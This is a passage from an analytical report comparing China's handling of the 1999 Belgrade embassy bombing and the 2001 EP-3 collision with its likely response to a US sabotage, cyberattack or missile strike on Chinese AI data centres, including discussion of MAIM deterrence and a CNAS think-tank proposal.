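On 7 May 2024, the 25th anniversary of the bombing, Xi arrived in Serbia on a state visit. "This we should never forget," he wrote about the attack in the Serbian newspaper *Politika*, according to the South China Morning Post. He added that China would never allow such a tragedy to happen again.

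China commemorates the bombing as part of its history of national humiliation. It has never officially accepted that the attack was a mistake. Cunningham told ChinaTalk that once a top leader has decided such a question, later evidence does little to change the official position. Aleksandar Mitić, who reported on the war from Belgrade and Kosovo, thinks Chinese trust in the United States never recovered.

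This memory would make a new crisis harder to settle. A Chinese leader would find it difficult to accept an American claim that another attack was an accident, because the public has heard for 25 years that the last such claim was false. He would also find it harder to settle for an apology and compensation. In the official story, the United States could bomb the embassy because China was weak, and China has since grown strong. A leader who responded to a new attack as Jiang did would lead people to ask why China had not used that strength.

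But remembering the bombing does not commit Xi to any particular action. His promise to prevent another attack appeared in a friendly article for a Serbian audience and did not say what China would do. In the survey experiments, Chinese citizens punished leaders for failing to carry out explicit threats of force, not vague ones. The party also decides how prominently to mark the anniversary, so it could play down the comparison if it wanted a quick settlement. That would be easier after a collision at sea than after a strike that killed people on Chinese soil.

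### Should the 1999 case still count as de-escalation?

Both crises de-escalated, in the sense that the disputes became less intense, whether or not their causes had gone away. Within months of the bombing the two governments were negotiating over trade and compensation, and China's weapons programmes did not reopen the dispute. The programmes were meant to give China better options in a future conflict, above all over Taiwan, rather than to retaliate for the bombing, and China did not use its new cyber forces to punish the United States for it.

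The 1999 bombing is good evidence that China may calm a dispute within months and still treat it as a reason to arm for years. It is weaker evidence that China would calm the next dispute, because Jiang concluded from the bombing that he had too few ways to pressure the United States, and he set out to get more.

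## Has China reacted the same way in later crises?

China protested loudly in most of its later disputes and did not go to war in any of them. But it has seldom asked for an apology since 2001, and it has used ships, missiles and trade restrictions much more readily than it did under Jiang. None of the later cases closely matches the earlier two, because no Chinese soldier or diplomat is publicly known to have died in an encounter with American forces since 2001.

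| Dispute | Trigger | Beijing's demand | Pressure | Contact | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Impeccable*, 2009 | US surveillance ship near Hainan | Stop surveillance in China's economic zone | Five vessels blocked the ship | Foreign ministers met within days | Surveillance continued |
| Islands, 2012 | Japan bought three disputed islands | Cancel the purchase | Patrol ships, marches, boycotts | Few high-level meetings for two years | Vague joint text in 2014; patrols continue |
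| India, 2020 | Deadly border clash | Investigate and punish Indian troops | Large troop deployments | Commanders and ministers kept talking | Patrol agreement in 2024 |
| US war scare, 2020 | Chinese fear of an American attack | None in public | None in public | Generals spoke by telephone | The fear passed |
| Taiwan, 2022 | Nancy Pelosi's visit | Cancel the visit | Missiles, exercises, suspended talks | Military talks cut | Military talks resumed by early 2024 |
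| Balloon, 2023 | US shot down a Chinese balloon | None of substance | Protest | China refused a defence call | Talks resumed within months |
| Japan, 2025–26 | Prime minister's remark on Taiwan | Retract it | Travel warnings, trade bans | Diplomats met, without result | No retraction |

### A surveillance ship near Hainan, 2009

Of the later crises, the *Impeccable* incident most closely resembles the 2001 collision. On 8 March 2009 the *Impeccable*, an unarmed US Navy ship that tracks submarines with a towed sonar, was working about 75 miles south of Hainan. According to the Pentagon, five Chinese vessels surrounded it and one came within 25 feet. Their crews dropped wood in its path and tried to hook the sonar cable with poles, and the Americans turned a fire hose on them. Only one of the five vessels belonged to the Chinese navy, so Beijing could obstruct the Americans with little risk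 of a clash between warships.

China said the ship had no right to work in its economic zone without permission. It asked for an end to such missions, as it had in 2001, but this time there were no deaths to apologise for. The United States sent a destroyer to escort the *Impeccable* and continued its missions. Yang Jiechi, the foreign minister, who had been ambassador to the United States during the EP-3 crisis, arrived in Washington a few days later on a planned visit. He and the secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, agreed that the two countries should avoid such incidents.

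### Japan in 2012 and India in 2020

In September 2012 the Japanese government bought three islands from their private owner. Japan administers the islands, which it calls the Senkakus, but China also claims them and calls them the Diaoyus. The government said it wanted to keep them out of the hands of Tokyo's nationalist governor, who had planned to buy them. China called the purchase invalid and sent patrol ships into the surrounding waters within days. Crowds marched in about 100 Chinese cities and wrecked Japanese shops and cars until the police shut the protests down after 18 September, the anniversary of Japan's 1931 invasion of Manchuria.

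The marches followed much the same course as those of 1999, but the dispute lasted far longer. In November 2014 the Chinese and Japanese governments published a text acknowledging "different views" about the tensions around the islands. Japan kept the islands it had bought, and Chinese ships have patrolled there ever since.

The clash with India on 15 June 2020 was much bloodier. Soldiers fought with clubs and rocks in the Galwan Valley, on the disputed border, and 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died. Two days later, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told his Indian counterpart to investigate thoroughly, punish those responsible and control India's frontline troops. Unlike in 1999, China did not ask for an apology.

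China also kept its own losses secret for eight months. In 1999, by contrast, state media publicised the three deaths in Belgrade for days. The secrecy suggests that the leaders wanted to keep the public calm. Army commanders held talks before and after the clash, but both countries kept tens of thousands of troops near the front until they agreed on patrols in October 2024.

### Missiles around Taiwan, 2022

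Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022 despite repeated Chinese warnings. China began live-fire exercises in six zones around the island the day after she left. Taiwan said China fired 11 ballistic missiles. Japan said that five had landed in its exclusive economic zone and that four had probably flown over Taiwan.

China also cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States and suspended cooperation on five other subjects, including drugs and climate change. It had used the same method in 1999, but this time it acted on a larger scale and also fired missiles, even though it was responding to a visit in which nobody was hurt.

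Beijing still took care to avoid a fight with the Americans. It published the exercise zones in advance and did not start the exercises until Pelosi's plane had left. Zhang Tuosheng's history of Chinese crises, translated by CSIS, includes a category for such behaviour, in which a government mainly tries to control a crisis but uses limited military confrontation to help do so. The White House was also careful, and postponed an intercontinental missile test.

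Chinese aircraft seldom crossed the middle of the Taiwan Strait before the August 2022 exercises, but did so routinely afterwards. As with the patrols around the Japanese islands, China used a dispute to establish a military presence and then kept it.

### The balloon and the refused call, 2023

China was the intruder in early 2023, when a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. The United States said the balloon was spying. China said it was a weather airship that had blown off course, and expressed regret that it had entered American airspace, much as Ambassador Prueher had expressed regret over the EP-3's landing. On 4 February an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina.

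China protested that the shootdown was an overreaction. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, straight after the shootdown, but Wei refused. Five days later, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman explained that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Wu gives the same reason for why Jiang delayed taking Clinton's call in 1999.

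China's silence on 1 April 2001 was due in good part to slow decisions and an understaffed ministry. By 2023 the Chinese and US militaries had a working telephone link, but China protested by declining to use it, a problem that a better line would not fix.

### The war scare of 2020

Chinese military leaders did take an American call in October 2020, when they feared that the United States would attack before its presidential election. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss*, a study of how the two governments manage crises, counts this "October Surprise" among nine major crises since 1949. It is the only one after the EP-3 collision.

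General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, on 30 October and assured him that no attack was coming. Milley told Congress the following year that intelligence had convinced him the Chinese really feared an attack. Beijing made no public threat, and the scare passed.

This is the only later case in which China's leaders apparently expected a deliberate American attack. They were willing to listen to reassurance, but they had suffered no damage, and Milley could truthfully say that no attack was planned. An American general calling after a real strike could not offer the same reassurance.

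### Pressure without casualties, 2025 and 2026

Three disputes show how China now responds when it feels wronged, though no incident in 2025 or 2026 closely matches the bombing or the collision.

The first was over trade. In October 2025 China announced export controls on rare earths, the metals in many magnets and electronics, soon after Washington had extended its own export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. President Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. After he met Xi on 30 October, both governments suspended the new restrictions for a year. China could now make Washington suspend a measure by threatening American factories with shortages, whereas in 1999 it had only hoped that American guilt would improve the terms of its WTO entry.

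In November 2025 Japan's new prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal test for using Japanese forces. China demanded that she retract the remark, but she did not. It warned its citizens against travelling to Japan, stopped seafood imports and later banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces. China put heavy pressure on Japan over a remark, but it still did not use force.

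The third dispute was about hacking. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they accused of attacking computer systems for the NSA, and offered rewards for their capture. They said the targets included Heilongjiang province's energy, transport and water systems. In October China's security ministry accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps the country's standard time. If the accusations are true, these were deliberate operations against Chinese infrastructure, and Beijing's visible response was to publicise them and protest. But the alleged intrusions caused no reported destruction, and China may have responded in secret.

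### How China's position has changed

The table compares conditions in 1999–2001 with the latest figures. The Pentagon estimated the recent warhead numbers in its December 2025 report and the recent missile numbers in its report a year earlier. The Federation of American Scientists estimated the older warhead figure.

| | 1999–2001 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | About 230 | Low 600s in 2024, with over 1,000 expected by 2030 |
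| Intercontinental missiles | About 20 | About 400 |
| Ballistic missiles with ranges of 1,000 to 5,500 km | A small force, almost all nuclear | About 1,800, many of them conventional |
| Chinese economy as a share of the American one, at market exchange rates | 11–13 per cent | Just over 60 per cent |
| Share of China's exports that go directly to the United States | About 21 per cent | About 11 per cent in 2025 |
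| Internet users in China | 4 million in mid-1999, 26 million in mid-2001 | About 1.1 billion |
| Large anti-foreign street protests | Allowed in 1999, prevented in 2001 | None since 2012 |

The missiles matter most in a dispute near China. In 2001, Kadena, the EP-3's base on Okinawa, was at the edge of the range of China's conventional missiles, and Guam was far beyond it. China can now hit both with conventional missiles.

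The export figure slightly overstates China's independence, because some Chinese goods reach American customers through Vietnam, Mexico and other countries. China also still wants American technology. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said China had ordered few of them because it was building its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". As an American official, Bessent has reasons to say Chinese chips are behind, but China's own effort to replace foreign chips shows that it regards its dependence on them as a weakness.

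Public anger has moved from the streets to social media. So many people followed Pelosi's flight to Taipei that Weibo, the Chinese social network, partly broke down. A prominent nationalist commentator had suggested that China could shoot at her escorts. When it did not, many users complained that their government looked weak, and censors removed posts, but nobody organised a march. Beijing had made vague threats and then disappointed some of its keenest supporters, yet it suffered no visible consequences.

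The government does not fully control street protests. In November 2022 people in several cities demonstrated against its strict Covid rules, and a few shouted for Xi to resign. The government dropped most of the rules within weeks. Those protests were about domestic issues, but the leaders of 1999 had feared that anger at foreigners would turn into the same kind of anger at the party.

### Xi's power and the purged generals

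In 2001 Jiang had to persuade his colleagues, some of whom wanted a more dramatic public stand. Xi has far more personal authority than Jiang had. He has led the party since 2012, abolished the presidency's two-term limit in 2018 and filled the Politburo Standing Committee with his own allies in 2022. He could probably approve a response much faster and with less debate, but fewer people could talk him out of a mistake.

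Leaders who decide quickly can still decide badly if their information is poor. The Quincy Institute warns that frightened subordinates may keep bad news from their leaders in a crisis, and that civilian and military intelligence agencies may withhold information from each other. The PLA's doubtful account of the EP-3 collision shows that leaders could be misinformed even under Jiang. The balloon may be a recent example. President Biden said in June 2023 that Xi had not known where it was, though Biden was not a neutral source.

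The purges have made the problem worse. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the other vice chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Zhang Shengmin, who runs the PLA's anti-corruption work, was the only one left of the six officers who had joined Xi on the commission in 2022.

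Zhang Youxia had fought against Vietnam, and few other senior Chinese officers have seen combat. Liu had helped repair relations with Washington by speaking to the top American officer in December 2023, in the call that reopened contact after Pelosi's visit. Their successors may be less willing to tell Xi that an operation is too risky, and less familiar to the Americans who would try to reach them in a crisis.

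Specialists disagree about how this affects the risk of war. Some expect Xi to be more cautious because he can't trust his commanders or be sure that the weapons they bought will work. The political scientist Taylor Fravel doubts that disarray in the PLA would stop him, since China has fought before when its forces were poorly prepared.

China's 1962 border war with India supports Fravel's argument. Mao had purged his defence minister three years earlier, and the country was recovering from famine. According to the history translated by CSIS, China had twice proposed a settlement and had pulled its troops back 20 kilometres. Its leaders then concluded that India was exploiting China's weakness to take territory, so they attacked despite that weakness. They declared a ceasefire about a month later and withdrew.

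The purges seem likely to make Xi more cautious about starting a war whose timing he can choose, such as an invasion of Taiwan. They are much less likely to restrain him if he thinks an enemy has struck first because the PLA looks leaderless.

### The military hotlines

China and the United States have many agreements about talking to each other. Besides the 2008 defence hotline and the 2014 rules for encounters, the Quincy Institute lists a 1998 maritime consultation agreement, a second 2014 memorandum on giving notice of major military activities, a 2016 cybercrime hotline and a 2019 crisis communication working group. The 1998 agreement was already in force when the EP-3 collided with Wang Wei's fighter. The institute describes these agreements as limited "rules of the road" for forces on routine duty, which do little to prepare the senior leaders who would make decisions in a serious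 crisis.

The working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. According to the American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), the two sides discussed "additional channels" and quicker ways to communicate. The Americans call the meeting annual, but there have been only four in seven years, by the Chinese defence ministry's count in Xinhua's *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026).

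The delegates were also fairly junior. A Pentagon director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia met a senior colonel who is deputy head of a PLA foreign affairs bureau. Officials at this level can usefully agree on procedures and get to know each other, but they would not decide whether a minister takes a call.

The two militaries are slowly moving toward a more formal agreement. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In mid-November, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026) relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that disagreements within the American administration were holding up the talks. The two sides had hoped to finish before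 Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's account of that meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a memorandum.

### The AI dialogue

The two governments have also begun to talk about AI. Officials had met once before, in Geneva in May 2024, but achieved little. The new dialogue opened in September 2026 as part of the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Within days, Trump and Xi agreed to make it permanent, hold another round in November and set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents.

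*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts side by side. They nearly match, except that the American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The two governments' versions of Prueher's letter in 2001 differed more.

Bessent expected the dialogue to cover the alert channel and methods of testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its models. But two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne mentioned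 in its summit coverage that the November round took place.

At Shenzhen the leaders discussed human control of AI. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne. His wording varied from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", which are very different promises. In the Chinese text, which is broader and vaguer, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control, but he did not mention the armed forces.

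So far the AI channel is meant for accidents, when one government calls to admit a problem with its own technology. Both sides have an interest in answering such a call. The channel has no announced role if one government suspects the other of sabotage, and because it grew out of trade talks, the officials who know it best may not be the ones handling a military crisis. It could still help a little if a data centre failed for no clear reason, because Beijing could use it to ask a question before making an accusation.

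### Which reasons for restraint remain

Trade gives Xi less reason for restraint than it gave Jiang. China sells a smaller share of its exports to the United States, has already lived through a tariff war and can retaliate with rare earths. But China still cares about trade with the United States. In September the Chinese and American leaders approved mutual tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and extended the 2025 truce, according to Xinhua. The Singapore broadcaster CNA (not the American research organisation) reported in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that analysts thought new American chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington could all strain the détente.

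Military weakness has faded even more as a reason for restraint, at least near China's coast. The weapons China has built since 1999 give Xi ways to hurt the United States that Jiang lacked. The danger of nuclear war restrains both governments, and a larger Chinese arsenal does not remove that danger. But China's leaders may feel safer taking limited military action if they think their nuclear forces will deter Washington from escalating.

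Fear of disorder is harder to judge. The police are much better at preventing marches than they were in 1999, but the protests of 2022 suggest that Xi would still worry about a crisis that cut people's incomes or electricity.

Jiang's personal commitment to good relations with the United States ended with his leadership, but for now Xi has one of his own. He met Trump three times in 2026 and expected a fourth meeting in December. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* describes how Beijing has promoted the phrase "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" since their May summit, and how the White House then adopted it. Xi has a reason to protect a policy he is personally associated with. A U.S. attack on China would also embarrass him, as the embassy bombing embarrassed Jiang in May 1999.

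Of the patterns seen in 1999 and 2001, China's wish to avoid killing Americans has lasted best. Chinese forces have harassed American ships and aircraft and fired missiles around Taiwan, but they did not attack US forces in any of these cases. The Quincy Institute judges that leaders on both sides tried to limit or avoid direct combat in nearly every crisis since 1949, with Korea the major exception. However, none of the cases since 2001 followed a deliberate and destructive US attack on Chinese soil.

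## How would an attack on China's AI infrastructure differ?

The proposals to attack China's AI projects come from analysts outside the US government. Such an attack would differ from the 1999 and 2001 incidents because Washington could not call it an accident. Most of the differences make a harsh Chinese response more likely, with secret sabotage the main exception.

### Why anyone discusses such an attack

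Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence means AI that exceeds them in every field of strategic importance. The argument starts from a forecast that the first country to build either might use it to improve its AI even faster, until its rivals could no longer catch up or defend themselves. A government that expects this has a motive to wreck the leading project early.

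In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, turned this motive into a theory of deterrence. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue, in a passage quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that a superintelligence endangers other countries whether its makers lose control of it or keep control and use it, so rivals "will act to disable threatening AI projects". The means range from covert operations that spoil training runs (the long computations that produce a model) to physical damage. A shorter version of the argument, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, adds that the United States must make clear that it will retaliate against rival projects aimed at superintelligence.

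Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the theory into three claims and puts a probability on each. He makes China the attacker, though he notes that the same logic could apply with the roles swapped:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 per cent).
2. If so, China sabotages American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months (60 per cent).
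3. If so, the United States gives way instead of risking a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as described. With the roles reversed, the third claim is that China would give way after an American attack.

Not all of Delaney's reasons for expecting Washington to give way apply to Beijing. One is that a democratic government would prefer a negotiated settlement to a nuclear war its voters do not want, but China's leaders do not answer to voters. Another is that a China worried enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own AI. Delaney thinks an attacker that sabotaged its rival while racing ahead would probably provoke escalation. If the United States attacked to stop China from getting AGI first, Beijing could easily see the attack that way.

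In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. He also doubts that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest, because rivals could probably steal the model and could protect their nuclear forces well enough to strike back. If he is right, an attacker would risk war to prevent a dominance that might not happen.

### What Stokes recommended and what he said

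The proposal that drew the most attention in China appeared in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote it. He assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. He does not think building AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a government would still have to turn it into wealth and military power.

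The report makes nine recommendations, none of them for bombing. The relevant one is to run an exercise exploring when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. The next is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and another is to create diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China.

Stokes does discuss the use of force elsewhere in the report. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes him as writing that a country that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He also notes that conventional bombs can destroy data centres. But he calls bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration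 Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on Developpez.com.

At an online event on 3 September, Stokes went further, saying that the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to judge whether extreme measures were justified. The options under discussion included strikes on the data centres that train and run Chinese AGI, according to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the controversy. It adds that Stokes admitted such options could draw the two countries into full-scale war. He was asking officials to prepare for a decision, not telling them which one to take. The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), is fair, but a reader who misses the word "consider" could think he was recommending strikes.

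William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, objected that strikes would risk a war between two nuclear powers. He also thought it extremely reckless to attack data centres because of how China might or might not use them later. This second objection is especially relevant to China's response, because Beijing would very probably tell its public that the Americans had bombed a civilian industry. CNAS accepts that AGI might not arrive at one observable moment, so Washington could be acting on a disputed guess about what was running inside a building.

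### How China reacted

Chinese coverage in early September quoted no official statement on Stokes's ideas. Guancha, a nationalist news site in Shanghai, reported them on 4 September without citing any ministry. It restated China's general position that humans must keep control of military AI and that nobody should turn technology into a weapon. It also said that a think-tank report is not a US government decision, but that open discussion of such strikes poisoned the atmosphere.

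The government may have thought the report too minor to answer, or may have wanted to avoid a dispute three weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. Silence also avoided the risk, found in the survey experiments, of disappointing Chinese citizens by making an explicit threat and not carrying it out. Not responding kept Beijing's options open, but it also left Washington without an official warning to consider.

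Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai AI research institute, argued that Stokes had misunderstood the technology. He told Kankan News that Americans were treating AGI like a nuclear weapon. He compared it to the internet, as a foundation for almost all future technology, and said the United States was growing impatient in the AI race.

The harshest reaction came from Hu Xijin, the retired editor of the state-owned *Global Times*. He wrote that China should treat a strike on Chinese data centres as a declaration of war and first hit American bases and American-owned data centres in the Asia-Pacific. If the strike had landed on the Chinese mainland, he wrote, China must also hit targets in the United States. He suggested using an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead, which he said would cost no more than a few hundred million yuan. He also wanted China to have more than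 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

Hu Xijin wrote that he was speaking as a private person and that officials in neither country discuss such scenarios in public. His record as a guide to policy is poor. In 2022 he suggested that China could shoot at Nancy Pelosi's escorts, and it did not. He also said he wanted to prevent a war by making sure Americans like Stokes never dared to consider a strike, which gives him a reason to overstate what China would do.

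His article is better evidence of the advice a Chinese leader would hear from nationalists after a strike. Some of that advice would be very dangerous to follow, because American officers watching an intercontinental missile approach could not be sure before it landed that its warhead was conventional. They might respond as if it were nuclear.

### Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Governments have begun to treat data centres as military targets. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another in Bahrain, which Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, calls the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. The *South China Morning Post* also reported the attacks. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a list of dozens more facilities, run by Microsoft, Google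 and other American firms. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* expects such sites to attract more attention from adversaries who want to hurt their rivals.

The Gulf strikes are a precedent for the choice of target, but a poor guide to how China would respond. Iran was retaliating in a war already under way, and it hit an American company's buildings in other countries. An American strike on China would start the fighting and hit Chinese territory. Iran's strikes better illustrate one possible reply, since Hu Xijin also put American data centres near China among his first targets.

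### The two old cases and three possible attacks

The comparison below covers three hypothetical American attacks. In the first, saboteurs or hackers secretly damage a data centre and Washington denies involvement. In the second, Washington disables data centres with cyberattacks and admits it. In the third, Washington destroys them with conventional missiles or bombs.

| | Embassy, 1999 | EP-3, 2001 | Covert sabotage | Open cyberattack | Missile strike |
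|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Disputed | Neither side alleged a planned crash | Deliberate but denied | Deliberate and admitted | Deliberate and admitted |
| Location | Belgrade | Off Hainan | Mainland China | Mainland China, through networks | Mainland China |
| Chinese deaths | 3 | 1 | Probably none or few | Probably none, unless power fails widely | Probably some |
| Attribution | Clear within hours | Clear at once | Doubtful, perhaps for months | Clear | Clear |
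| Could it continue? | The air war did, but the embassy was hit once | The flights resumed | Yes, unseen | Yes | Yes |
| What China lost or would lose | An embassy | A pilot and a fighter | Time and trust in its systems | Computing power for days or months | Data centres worth billions of dollars |
| Apology | Given, for a mistake | "Very sorry", for the loss | None while Washington denies it | Only for side effects | Only for the deaths |

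### Intent and apology

Intent is the clearest reason to expect a harsher response. In 1999 and 2001 China's leaders could bargain with the American president because they probably did not think he had ordered the harm. An open attack on data centres would almost certainly need the president's order. Chinese leaders could not blame it on a rogue officer or an outdated map, and they would very probably see it as American policy.

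An admitted attack would also rule out an apology, the easiest way to settle the dispute. Clinton could apologise for the bombing because he called it a mistake, and Prueher could write "very sorry" because nobody had planned the collision. After a missile strike, a president could express sorrow for the dead technicians but could hardly apologise for an attack he had just defended as necessary. This would almost certainly make a settlement harder, though the two governments might still find other terms, such as a promise of no further strikes or limits on both countries' AI.

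Unlike the embassy bombing and the EP-3 collision, covert sabotage might not be recognized as an attack, because a ruined cooling system may look like the result of bad maintenance. If the Chinese public never heard about the damage, Beijing would also have little need for an apology.

### Location and deaths

The location of a missile strike would probably also push China towards retaliation. The embassy in Belgrade belonged to China but stood in a country already at war, where China had no forces. Mainland data centres are on Chinese soil, within reach of Chinese air defences, and China can now hit nearby American bases with conventional missiles. A leader who did not respond with force to an attack on the mainland would find that decision much harder to justify than Jiang did.

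Location matters much less for a cyberattack, because nobody sees it cross a border. China's only visible response to the NSA intrusions it alleged in 2025 was publicity and protest, but that is weak evidence of how it would respond to a cyberattack that shut down a large data centre.

An attack with few deaths would make restraint easier. Data centres employ few people for their size, and a cyberattack might hurt nobody. If nobody died, there would be no ashes to bring home and no funerals for the news to cover. Delaney suggests that someone who prefers mutual sabotage to an American race should want data centres built in remote places, so that attackers could disable them while killing fewer people. But power stations are also part of AI infrastructure, and an attack on the grid could cut electricity to homes and hospitals.

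The effect of low casualties on China's response is uncertain. China fired missiles around Taiwan in 2022 over a visit in which nobody was hurt, and it concealed its own deaths for months after fighting India in 2020. How much its leaders care about deaths appears to depend partly on whether they want the public to know about them.

### Who did it?

China would probably respond later and more mildly if it were unsure who had attacked. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to a global cyberattack. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. Chinese officials facing an unexplained failure would have a similar problem, and would also have to consider whether their own engineers had caused it by mistake.

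This is only moderately reassuring, because a lack of proof protects either side less as the two grow more suspicious of each other. Beijing called the 1999 bombing deliberate before it could have investigated, and in 2001 it accepted a doubtful account from the PLA. Now that Americans have discussed sabotage openly, Chinese officials might also blame Washington for a fire that started by accident.

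### Would there be another attack?

An attack on an AI project would probably not end with one strike. A trained model is a set of files that engineers can copy to another site, and China could rebuild or move its computers. An attacker who wanted to stop the project rather than delay it would have to strike again. Even if Washington planned only one strike, Beijing could not be sure that no more would follow.

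China had less to fear from a repeat in 1999 and 2001. NATO kept bombing Yugoslavia but did not hit the embassy again, and the American flights that resumed in 2001 were a nuisance that China had lived with for years. If China's leaders expect more strikes on its AI infrastructure, they gain less by waiting. They would probably be more inclined to retaliate, to show that another strike would bring the attacker more harm than the first.

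The expectation of further attacks also gives China a reason to protect its remaining AI infrastructure. Delaney expects that a country under this kind of attack could put data centres underground or spread training across many sites. China could do both without using force, so this expectation need not lead to war.

### How much would China lose?

The financial loss would be larger than in either earlier case. The United States paid $28 million for the ruined embassy, while a large AI data centre costs billions. Delaney warns that a target may see an attack on its AI infrastructure as more hostile than the attacker intended, because that infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power.

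How much harsher this would make China's response depends on what its leaders expect from AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, about a race to AGI. Participants who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted the United States to respond more aggressively and bypass its normal government procedures. Chinese leaders who believed the same would probably see the destruction of their leading project as a threat to the country's future.

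Chinese leaders may not believe that their country's survival depends on one data centre. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so. Peng compares AI with the internet. A leader who saw AI that way, as a basis for the whole economy, would be angry about the damage from an attack but would have less reason to think China's survival was at stake.

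Stokes's scenario assumes that China is close to AGI, which is when its leaders would value the project most. An early strike would provoke less fear in Beijing, but it would also be the hardest to justify, because nobody could yet know whether the project would succeed.

### Could Beijing ignore a secret attack?

Covert sabotage could be easier to ignore than a bombed embassy. Television showed the ruins in Belgrade within hours, and students were marching before China's leaders had settled on their demands. If a training run failed for no obvious reason, there would be no pictures to broadcast and no protests. The leaders could investigate for months, then complain in private, retaliate in secret or do nothing. Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current practice. This supports Stokes's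 view that a cyberattack might not bring large-scale retaliation.

The secret might not last. Engineers would notice the damage, customers would notice a long outage, and an American official might talk. Once the public knew, the leaders would have to explain why they had kept quiet and how they meant to respond.

MAIM also depends on the victim knowing what happened. Sabotage that China mistakes for bad luck may delay one project, but it doesn't deter the next. To deter Beijing, Washington would have to let China's leaders understand who had done it and why, while hiding enough for them to avoid a public response. Washington might be able to do this through a private message, which would spare the leaders pressure from their own public. But they would still know that the attack was deliberate and that more could follow, which are two of the strongest reasons to retaliate.

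## What do the two crises suggest Beijing would do?

China settled both the 1999 bombing and the 2001 collision by bargaining, so it might also settle after an attack on its AI infrastructure. But its leaders regarded the collision as an accident and probably did not think Clinton had ordered the bombing. Their restraint is weak evidence of how they would respond to an attack that an American president ordered. China would probably hold back at first after secret sabotage and use force after a missile strike on the mainland. Its response to an open cyberattack is the hardest to predict.

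### Two readings of China's restraint

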